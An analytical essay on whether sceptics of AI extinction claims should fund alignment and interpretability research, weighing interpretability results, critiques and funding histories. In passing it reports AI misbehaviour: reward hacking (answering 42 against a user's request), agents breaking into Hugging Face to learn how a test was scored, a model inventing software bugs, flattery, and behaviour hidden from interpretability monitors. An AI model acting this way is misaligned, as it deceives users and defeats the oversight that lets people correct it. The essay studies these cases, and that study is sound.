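The best-known failure concerns sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had spent a lot of effort on them, and in 2025 they reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained several detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, one of Google's models, using 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 unfamiliar examples, which included new jailbreaks and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

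Detectors built from a few readable features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar requests. The researchers had expected them to do better because they would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every harmful request scores above every harmless one, the probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Detectors needed more than a single feature from a sparse autoencoder to fit the training data well, and those that combined about 20 still did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

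The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have succeeded by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues before training the probe, which may have improved its score. They suspect they could have found the clues without the autoencoders, given more time.

Other researchers had similar trouble. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to simpler detectors produced no consistent improvement, and that simpler methods could also find flaws in a dataset. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that the researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better, but promising results kept vanishing once they made a serious effort to build a good alternative. This is a reason to be cautious about interpretability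 results that lack such a comparison.

A doubter may like these results more than the researchers did. Linear probes, which performed better, also read activations, so they are interpretability tools too, and they need very little compute. The results count against the project of listing a model's concepts, which takes a lot of compute.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says it has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models, which still seems "far out of reach", and now chooses practical tasks on which it can measure success. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's notes, and to build more complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this approach with the work on Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting a direction worked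 better than more complex methods.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger's reply, objects that interpretability work judged by practical tasks has to compete with tests that don't look inside the model. Projects will then survive if they score well, whether or not they teach anyone how models work. This is a fair worry about science, but it shouldn't trouble a funder who wants fewer faulty products.

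The 2026 results include failures too. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI auditor 18 claims to check about what had gone on inside Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. The auditor did slightly better with the lens than with a sparse autoencoder. On four transcripts, it also did as well with the lens as with a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in full sentences. In another transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model had seen that even numbers earned a reward, and it answered 42. Here the auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the sentence-based tool. The comparison favours the sentence-based tool because the answer key came from earlier work with it.

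The lens is also poor at finding concepts with no one-word name, and some of its lists make no sense to people. Its most serious limitation follows from the line-width experiment. If a model can count characters without anything appearing in the lens, it might also carry out a well-practised harmful habit without the lens showing it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

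### Two standards of success

To someone who doubts the extinction claims, an interpretability tool is worth buying if it finds some faults more cheaply than other tests do. Suppose a company releases ten updates a year, each with one fault that its ordinary tests miss, and each fault costs $5 million. A tool that finds three of them saves $15 million. If the tool costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying even though it misses the other seven, provided that no cheaper test would have found the same three.

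Someone who fears a deceptive superhuman system has a harder requirement. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new system is deceptive. The tool would catch 80% of deceptive systems and wrongly accuse 5% of honest ones. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the system is deceptive falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

That is a big improvement, but nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Bringing the figure down to one in 10,000 would require a tool that misses only about one deceptive system in 2,600. Researchers would need to test it on roughly 8,000 deceptive systems without a miss to be reasonably confident it was that good. They have only a few planted examples, none of them superhuman.

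So a tool that is well worth having for someone who doubts the extinction claims can be nearly useless to someone who accepts them. Nanda takes the risk of extinction seriously and still thinks interpretability research is worth doing, but he no longer expects the field to meet the higher standard. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, reported his view that the most ambitious vision for interpretability is "probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a reader's post about the conversation, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

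Some other safety researchers were more critical in the discussion below the DeepMind post. One said he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of a published list of unsolved safety problems. Another complained that large parts of the safety field no longer even try to solve misalignment, and called the pragmatic turn another step in that direction. A third commenter replied that many small improvements can reduce the danger substantially.

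The third researcher's argument is strong if a company would release the system whatever the tool found. A fall from 20% to 5% is then very valuable, especially to a believer. But if the company would otherwise have held the system back, a clean result might lead it to release the system and accept a 5% risk. A believer can reasonably worry that a fairly good tool will lead to too much confidence.

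Training can also make a tool less reliable. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam and warns companies against training models directly on its readings, because a model could learn to produce good readings without becoming safer. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this in a promising experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained it to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task. On a test of whether it would admit to inventing software bugs, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens. A doubter can welcome the improvement in honesty, but a later auditor should be careful about counting those words as independent evidence of it.

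### Amodei's case for urgency

Amodei argues in a 2025 essay that people must learn to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He gives several reasons, and they don't all support the same deadline.

| Reason | Does it depend on a catastrophe? | Does it set a deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining loans and other decisions where the law requires it | No | No, though delay may cost sales |
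| Limiting errors in finance and safety-critical work | No | No |
| Learning from predictions about DNA and proteins | No | No |
| Blocking jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon | Partly, but not on extinction | Yes, as models learn more |
| Detecting deception and attempts to gain power | Mostly | Yes |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first two. Amodei wrote that it would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that need explanations, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest in interpretability too. A doubter therefore has less reason to fund this part of the work. Outside funders have more to contribute to the scientific part, because no single company captures the benefit of better biology. Amodei also says that academics can do much of the research without enormous computing power.

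The urgency comes mainly from the last reason. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he expected a reliable "MRI for AI" to take five to ten years, until 2030 to 2035. He wanted more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China, partly to gain time. Someone who expects such AI in the 2040s can accept his estimate for interpretability without seeing a race between the two. His commercial and scientific reasons for doing the work would still apply.

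Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Someone who doubts the extinction claims could call meeting that target a success, but someone who believes them and fears a single deceptive system would still have to ask about the problems that go undetected.

Amodei gives another reason that should appeal to both sides. He wrote that there was not yet truly compelling evidence that autonomous AI was dangerous, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The Hugging Face break-in hasn't settled whether models tend to seek power, because the agents broke in mainly to find out how a test was scored. If an interpretability tool found a plan to gain power inside an ordinary commercial model, that would be strong evidence against the doubter's view. Finding no such plan would be only weak evidence for that view if the tool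 missed as much as today's tools do.

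## Test the arguments that a doubter should oppose this research

So far, the worst outcome for a doubter who pays for this research has been wasted money. Some critics think the research can do harm by giving AI companies more power, speeding up the arrival of powerful systems, or passing off ordinary product development as safety. Others think the money would do more good elsewhere. Doubters should take these objections more seriously than believers do, because a believer can weigh a large reduction in extinction risk against them.

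### Obedient AI and concentrated power

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, began his career in alignment and interpretability. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, he said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. He worries more that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker. He had given many of his reasons in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, a 2025 essay. Together they suggest this argument:

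1. An AI takeover is unlikely, because power is spread through institutions that are hard to overthrow.
2. It is more likely that the people who control very capable AI will be malicious, reckless or simply too powerful.
3. Alignment research makes such systems better at carrying out those people's wishes.
4. So the research adds more to the likely danger than it removes from the unlikely one.

Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have almost solved the technical problem of making reactors and bombs do what their owners want. People still live in danger of nuclear war because the owners might want to use the bombs.

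The comparison works only if engineers can control AI about as well as they control a reactor. Casper wrote, in reply to a comment on his essay, that alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough. That claim has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He could answer that management was at fault, because OpenAI had seen warning signs and carried on.

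A commenter rightly told Casper that inventing the strictest precautions for studying dangerous viruses was not a waste of time, even though some scientists work without them. The world needs people to invent such precautions and other people to make laboratories use them. Casper agreed that alignment methods should exist but objected that leading companies gave them too much attention. By 2026 he had taken the much stronger position that the work on superintelligence should stop.

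Kokotajlo has described a similar concentration of power. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each run a few AIs, with a million copies of each, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He said that nobody currently chooses those minds' values because nobody has solved alignment. People who expect unaligned AI to take over will want alignment solved quickly, but solving it also lets a company's owners choose those values, which will concern anyone who shares Casper's worry.

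Casper's argument therefore succeeds if a company holds back a powerful system it can't fully control, because poor alignment then limits the company's power. If the company sells the system anyway, it becomes nearly as powerful as it would with a well-aligned one, and the public also has to live with a system that sometimes does things nobody wanted. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it released the flattering GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

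The invented doubter and believer from earlier show why the argument is harder for doubters to answer. The doubter put the chance of an AI takeover by the end of 2036 at 1.6%, and the believer put it at 24%. Suppose alignment research would halve both figures, and that a permanent seizure of power by a company or government would be just as bad as an AI takeover. On the doubter's numbers, the research would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a seizure by more than 0.8 percentage points. On the believer's numbers, the threshold is 12 points. Nobody knows the real increase, but 0.8 points is small. Casper puts his p(doom) at 5 to 10%, which he considers high enough to dominate decisions about what to work on, so he is a milder doubter than many who might use his argument.

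The argument applies most clearly to methods that would make a company's superhuman system follow the company's orders. It doesn't apply to outside auditing. In his essay, Casper calls for more government capacity, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters, and auditors help with at least the first two. The argument also doesn't apply to most work that protects users and the public. Casper himself spends about half his time on technical safeguards, such as training openly released models to stay safe when someone tampers with their internal numbers.

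A company could use interpretability to find and remove a disobedient habit in its model, but a regulator could use it to find out whether the company had trained a secret loyalty into the model. Casper is suspicious of the field, and in the discussion of his essay he listed it among those whose members act as though solving the technical problem were enough. But his argument gives a doubter reason to ask who will have the tools, and to prefer tools that outsiders can use.

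In a 2026 position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that existing methods for preventing harmful output also help anyone who wants to censor or manipulate people. A government can make a model refuse questions about a massacre with the same training a company uses to make it refuse questions about making a nerve agent. In one respect, this objection is stronger than the one about superintelligence, because it requires no forecast. But it is also a reason for research. Users can't object to censorship they can't detect, so someone has to work out how to discover what a model has learned to suppress.

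### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades and to remain a tool that people control. Their argument about alignment goes like this:

1. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts that the model doesn't have.
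2. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will therefore either block legitimate uses or fail to stop a determined attacker.
3. Defences at the point of attack work against people and AI systems alike.
4. So the main defences should be outside the model, and alignment can play only a limited part.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The criminal's software finds personal details on social media, prompts a model to write a persuasive email to each target, and uses the passwords that come back. The model can't tell whether the email is for fraud or marketing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which companies developed to stop human criminals, can still stop the attack. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor want checks on bioweapons where people buy and screen materials.

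They call this approach resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They think the same defences would protect people from a misaligned system. A company that gives each program access only to what it needs will lose less when one causes harm, whatever the reason.

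The first two premises are convincing for misuse but weaker for misalignment, where there may be no person who knows what the model is about to do. Outside limits also help less once an agent needs access to do its job. For example, a firm that lets an agent pay invoices can cap each payment, but it can't withdraw the agent's access to the bank account.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations won't give an AI system important work until it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. For example, no organisation would give more responsible work to a shopping robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to hurry. Alexander and other members of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project disputed this in a 2025 response, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, partly because doctors and other professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for such proof. A model that recognises tests, as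 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, may also do well at the lesser tasks without being reliable.

The essay also discusses the boat that circled a lagoon to collect points. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were both ineffective at their tasks and dangerous.

Anyone who uses the essay to oppose safety research has to ignore much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are "not against model alignment", which they credit with reducing biased and harmful outputs and making misuse somewhat harder for casual criminals. They consider deception by AI an important engineering problem. They want research on training methods less prone to reward hacking, and they point out that defenders can examine a system's internals, though how well this works depends partly on investment in interpretability.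 They also want more funding for research on risks, especially neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

They would object to the cost-benefit formula used earlier, because they think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. They prefer policies that help whether or not AI turns out to be normal, including research funding. Open release of models, by contrast, spreads power and helps defenders if AI is normal, but they admit that it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

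A doubter who accepts this argument should spend less on training models to refuse dangerous requests, particularly models that anyone can download and alter. Monitoring, methods for limiting what agents can do, and interpretability fit the argument well. If a billion dollars would fix more flaws in hospital software than in language models, the doubter should pay for the hospital software fixes first.

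### Training on human feedback and the speed of AI

Alignment research may also speed up AI by making it worth buying. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

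If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

The method made models far more useful. When OpenAI tested it in 2022, the people it hired preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Narayanan and Kapoor call alignment instrumental in bringing language models to market. Casper lists the 2017 paper that introduced the method among investments that were "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best".

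A critic can use this example to argue that alignment research brings powerful AI sooner, because its methods make models do what customers want and customers' money pays for larger models. Laws and defences would then have less time to catch up, so the critic concludes that a doubter who cares about ordinary harms should not fund the research.

The earlier point about added effect applies to harms as well as benefits. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that followed instructions and would have looked for another way to get one. A funder who brings such a discovery forward by six months is to blame for only six months of its harms. A critic who says companies would have done the useful part anyway can't reasonably hold the funder responsible for all of the acceleration.

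A doubter may also have no reason to mind if the research speeds up AI. A believer values a year's delay as time to prevent extinction, but someone who thinks AI will mostly cure diseases and cut costs sees it as a loss. The invented programme saved $2 billion a year out of $100 billion in ordinary harms. If a year of the programme moved the whole industry forward by a week, the extra week of harms would come to $1.9 billion. That would cancel nearly all the savings, but only if AI did nothing useful in that week. A doubter who thinks AI does more harm than good has a serious reason to worry about acceleration.

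The argument applies mainly to research that improves what customers see, such as training on preferences and making coding agents more reliable. It also applies somewhat to interpretability, since Amodei hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. Independent investigations of incidents and tests that expose new faults are less likely to speed anything up, though a company that learns about a fault may fix it and sell more.

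Researchers are poor judges of how much their own work speeds up AI development. *What just happened?*, a post about the field's recent history, describes people inside AI companies using "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without their alignment-branded work. Many futures are possible, and it is easy to pick one in which the project helps. A funder should ask someone outside the project to estimate its effect on speed.

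### Safety scores that measure general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They collected scores from 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and reduced each model's results to one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer result.

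| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Answering ambiguous questions without stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
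| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and suggest that researchers applying for grants face a similar temptation.

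One of their examples shows how it can happen without any dishonesty. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, and lower is better. It averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy, but the more accurate one gets the better score.

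A doubter could argue from these results that much safety research pursues gains that larger models will bring anyway, so funding it adds nothing. This is right about work that aims only to raise such a score. But the lower half of the table contradicts any general claim that AI gets safer as it gets more capable. The more capable models repeated users' opinions more often and showed more knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues, several of them from the Center for AI Safety, want researchers to move to problems that will persist as models grow.

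A high correlation across models also doesn't prove that a method is useless. The Brier score can fairly compare two methods on the same model, and a long reading test can show that an oversight method works if the same judge does better with it than without it. Ren and colleagues know this, but they think people ignore these conditions once a benchmark becomes popular.

Their study is now two years old, and later checks have found less consistent results. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose to use dangerous capabilities, and found only a weak relationship with a popular measure of general ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76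 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16, so how closely R-Judge appeared to track general knowledge depended on which score a company reported.

The headline score had a worse fault, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. The score combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 53% of the records were unsafe, so such a program would be right 53% of the time and catch every unsafe record. Wang and colleagues also found a mistake of their own. In their first seven models, doing well on one safety test seemed to go with doing badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models there was almost no relationship (0.02). Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is better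 than seven, but still small.

Other researchers found that safety benchmarks measure different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of unnecessary refusals, so a high safety score may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently.

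These results undermine claims of progress in alignment more than they undermine alignment research. They also provide little evidence about interpretability, because Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency for lack of established benchmarks. A doubter who is asked to fund work to raise a safety score should ask what the next, larger model would score without that funding. The results are another reason to spend outside money on better tests.

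### Present harms

In March 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. Gebru had helped measure one such harm in 2018, when she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

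Critics with this outlook can make a simple case against funding alignment. Discrimination and surveillance are hurting identifiable people now, and money and skilled researchers are scarce. If auditing hiring software or challenging police cameras would prevent more suffering, the money and researchers should go to that work instead. Someone who doubts the extinction claims has already given up the usual answer that extinction would be so much worse.

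The argument is strongest where AI works as its owner intends. A government that tracks dissidents with facial recognition has no alignment problem, and a more reliable system would make things worse for the dissidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of AI's largest harms, including mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press, to come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. Laws, courts and journalists can do more about these harms than alignment or interpretability research can.

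The research is more relevant to discrimination. Desai and colleagues found that one widely used bias score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model, so a company may believe it has reduced prejudice when it has only improved the model's reasoning. People who care most about present harms have good reason to want research that would catch this mistake.

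Money is also harder to move than the argument implies. A charity with $10 million has to choose between civil-rights enforcement and AI research, but a legislature can fund them from different budgets, so cutting one may not help the other. Skills don't transfer perfectly either, although Casper's move into public policy shows that some people can switch. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field matter more once funding bodies and university departments adopt them. A fund that defines AI safety as preventing catastrophe will turn down a bias audit even if the audit would prevent more harm per dollar.

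So the argument can give a particular donor a reason to fund something else first, but not a reason to oppose alignment research. Opposing it would require a further claim, such as that the research or the warnings behind it draw attention away from present harms, which experiments have begun to test.

### What a doubter must believe to stay in favour

A doubter who still supports the research has to believe that it won't give AI companies much more power over everyone else. That is easy to believe about tools that auditors, courts and users can operate themselves, but hard to believe about a method that mainly makes one company's most capable system more obedient. A doubter who finds Casper persuasive can refuse to fund such methods and still fund the rest.

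The doubter must also think that more funding for this research will achieve something that cheaper measures won't. Software patches, restricted permissions and anti-discrimination audits already address many of the harms. Research is most worth funding where an agent needs substantial access to do its job, or where nobody can yet measure the fault.

Finally, to support the research, the doubter has to believe either that it speeds AI up very little or that faster AI does little harm. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good, and that a project would bring it forward by months, should oppose that project even if they put the chance of extinction at zero.

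## Check whether extinction warnings bring in money and public support

A doubter who wants more alignment and interpretability research may reduce it by arguing in public that extinction claims are overblown. Some funders support the research because they fear extinction, and they may stop if the doubter persuades them.

As an invented example, suppose funders outside the AI companies give $200 million a year, and half of it comes from people who would stop giving if they no longer feared extinction. If doubters persuade the people who give a tenth of that half, the research loses $10 million a year. If only a twentieth of the $200 million depended on the fear, persuading the same share would lose it $1 million. Doubters therefore need to know how much of the money depends on belief in the extinction claim, and how much of that belief comes from public warnings.

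### A test for whether a warning caused a grant

An extinction warning may not be the reason for a grant that follows it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and that the faster development then led to more concern about extinction. The paper presents this as a simpler explanation for commercial investment than some critics' view that extinction talk drew investors to AI. ChatGPT's popularity could have increased research funding in the same way, even without the warnings.

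To test a particular funding decision, record five facts about it:

- The date
- The sum
- The reason the funder gave
- What the funder already believed about extinction
- Whether the funder had planned the spending before the warnings

A warning can't have caused a funding decision made before it. If the decision came later but the funder already feared extinction, the latest warning probably made little difference. The best evidence that a warning brought in money would be a funder who had no plan to pay, changed their mind after hearing the warning, and cited it as the reason.

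The table applies the test to eight decisions and uses two public statements as reference points. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for research to keep AI beneficial. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

| Decision | Date and sum | Stated reason | Did the funder fear extinction? | Timing |
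|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute | January 2015, $10m | Keeping AI beneficial | Yes, publicly since 2014 | Days after the open letter |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | February 2025, about $40m | Reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI | Yes, for about a decade | Part of a long-running programme |
| Open Philanthropy's joint programme with the US National Science Foundation | Early 2023, $20m | Making AI safe in high-stakes settings | Open Philanthropy did, but the government agency gave no sign of it | Before the May 2023 statement |
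| Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | August 2016, about $70m | Helping military users understand and trust AI | No sign of it | After the 2015 letter, with no visible link |
| Interpretability item in the US AI Action Plan | July 2025, no sum | Making AI predictable enough for defence | No sign of it | After the 2023 statement, with no visible link |
| Venture investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company | April 2025, $50m; February 2026, $150m | Building and selling tools | One investor, Anthropic, has warned of it | Before the September 2026 warnings |
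| UK taskforce on foundation models | April 2023, £100m | British capability and reliable AI | Not at the time | Before the May 2023 statement |
| UK Alignment Project | July 2025, £15m; £27m by February 2026 | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Some partners did | Before the September 2026 warnings |

None of the eight is a clear case of a public warning persuading a previously unconcerned funder, though several depended on people who feared extinction.

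### Funders who fear extinction

Musk comes closest to being a donor who gave because of a warning. In August 2014 he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. He had attended the conference that led to the open letter, so he can't have learned much from the letter itself, and Bostrom's book may have influenced him more.

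The letter that went with his money called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, said that they "must do what we want them to do", and didn't mention extinction. In July 2015 the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, including just over $1 million from Open Philanthropy. A researcher could sign the letter and take a grant without any view on whether AI would kill everyone. The donor did have a view on that, though, so a doubter who wanted the grants to continue had some reason not to challenge him.

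Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, matters much more over the longer period. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made advanced AI a priority in the mid-2010s because its staff thought AI could cause a global catastrophe, and it has since given hundreds of millions of dollars to the field. Its February 2025 call for proposals covered 21 research areas. Many of these would interest people who doubt the extinction claims, but the budget existed because the staff took the risk of catastrophe seriously.

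Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes how a few such funders built the network of organisations that work on AI safety policy. He names Open Philanthropy as the most important and adds FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, "for a time". FTX's grants stopped when it collapsed in November 2022, for reasons unrelated to the arguments about AI. The research can therefore depend as much on a donor's wealth as on the donor's beliefs.

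So few people control so much of the money that a sceptic could do real damage by persuading a handful of them. But these funders are unusually hard to persuade, because they have heard the objections for a decade and employ people to assess them. They are unlikely to learn anything new from a newspaper column calling extinction talk overblown.

Through the programme with the National Science Foundation, the donors' money can reach researchers who don't share their fears. The call for proposals covered systems that withstand extreme events and ways of monitoring them for unsafe behaviour, so an engineer who had never thought about superintelligence could apply. The research therefore doesn't depend on researchers agreeing about extinction, but it could still lose its funding if the donors changed their minds.

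### Funders with other reasons

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 because soldiers and intelligence analysts had to decide whether to trust a machine's advice. A system that picks out a vehicle in a drone image is much less useful if nobody can tell why it chose that vehicle. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and its rationale did not depend on the extinction warnings in Bostrom's book.

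The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives a similar reason. It says developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The plan doesn't specify an amount of funding, and the recommendation doesn't itself provide any.

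Even here, people who fear extinction may have had some influence. Researchers worried about hostile AI developed the idea of AI control, and without their work officials might have had less to recommend. That influence would have come more from the research, and the private beliefs behind it, than from public warnings.

Goodfire's investors, who expect to make money, put in $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, far more than most grant programmes in the field provide. Anthropic joined the first round, so at least one investor cared about extinction risk, but Menlo Ventures and B Capital, which led the first and second rounds, are ordinary venture firms. A dollar of venture investment buys less public knowledge than a dollar of grants, because a company spends part of its capital on sales and on products that outsiders can't examine.

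The sums in the table cannot be added up to show which type of funder matters most, because grants pay for research directly, equity pays for a business, and the Alignment Project combines public and private money. They do show the rough scale of funding announced in 2025 and early 2026: $200 million of venture capital in one interpretability company, about $40 million in one philanthropic call, and £27 million in the British government's joint fund. AI companies also spend heavily on their own researchers. Scepticism about extinction threatens the philanthropic money most. It is much less likely to deter investors who want a product or a defence agency that wants reliable equipment.

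### Two British cases

The UK government mentioned its taskforce in a review of defence and foreign policy on 13 March 2023, before that month's open letter calling for a pause. It announced the £100 million on 24 April, five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have produced the money. In the announcement, the government talked mainly about building up British capability and using AI reliably in public services.

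Extinction warnings may well have changed what the £100 million paid for. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He was an investor who had written in April about a dangerous race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce had a new name and was focusing on risks from the most advanced models. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech, and the next month the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Without the warnings, the money might have gone to a British language model or to software for hospitals. So a test that records only who paid and when will miss some of the warnings' effects.

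In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, with partners including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI later added £5.6 million. The government had put less emphasis on "safety" and then paid for more alignment research, which should encourage a doubter who wants to do the same, though only to a limited extent, because some of the institute's researchers and partners had worried about loss of control all along.

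### After the September 2026 warnings

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 is a more recent test. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* reports that politicians seized on the warnings to call for hearings and pauses. Senator Sanders, for example, promised a bill. But hearings and pauses don't fund research.

So far, no government or major funder appears to have committed new research money because of those warnings. Coxon's promised gift to safety organisations isn't evidence that his warning persuaded anyone else. The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose advisory panel Gowers joined, would count as money raised by the warnings only if its backers decided to fund it after 8 September. The Alignment Project's £27 million was in place months before that date.

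It is too soon to call this a failure. Musk pledged his gift within days of the 2015 letter, but researchers didn't receive the grants until that summer. Governments usually take longer because ministries have to find the money in their budgets. A fair test would be whether the 2027 budgets contain anything that officials had not already planned. If they don't, the doubter will have good evidence that even very prominent warnings do little for research.

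### Whether extinction stories crowd out other concerns

The warnings could still help or harm the research through public opinion. Critics such as Stilgoe fear that extinction stories draw attention away from harms already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

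Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

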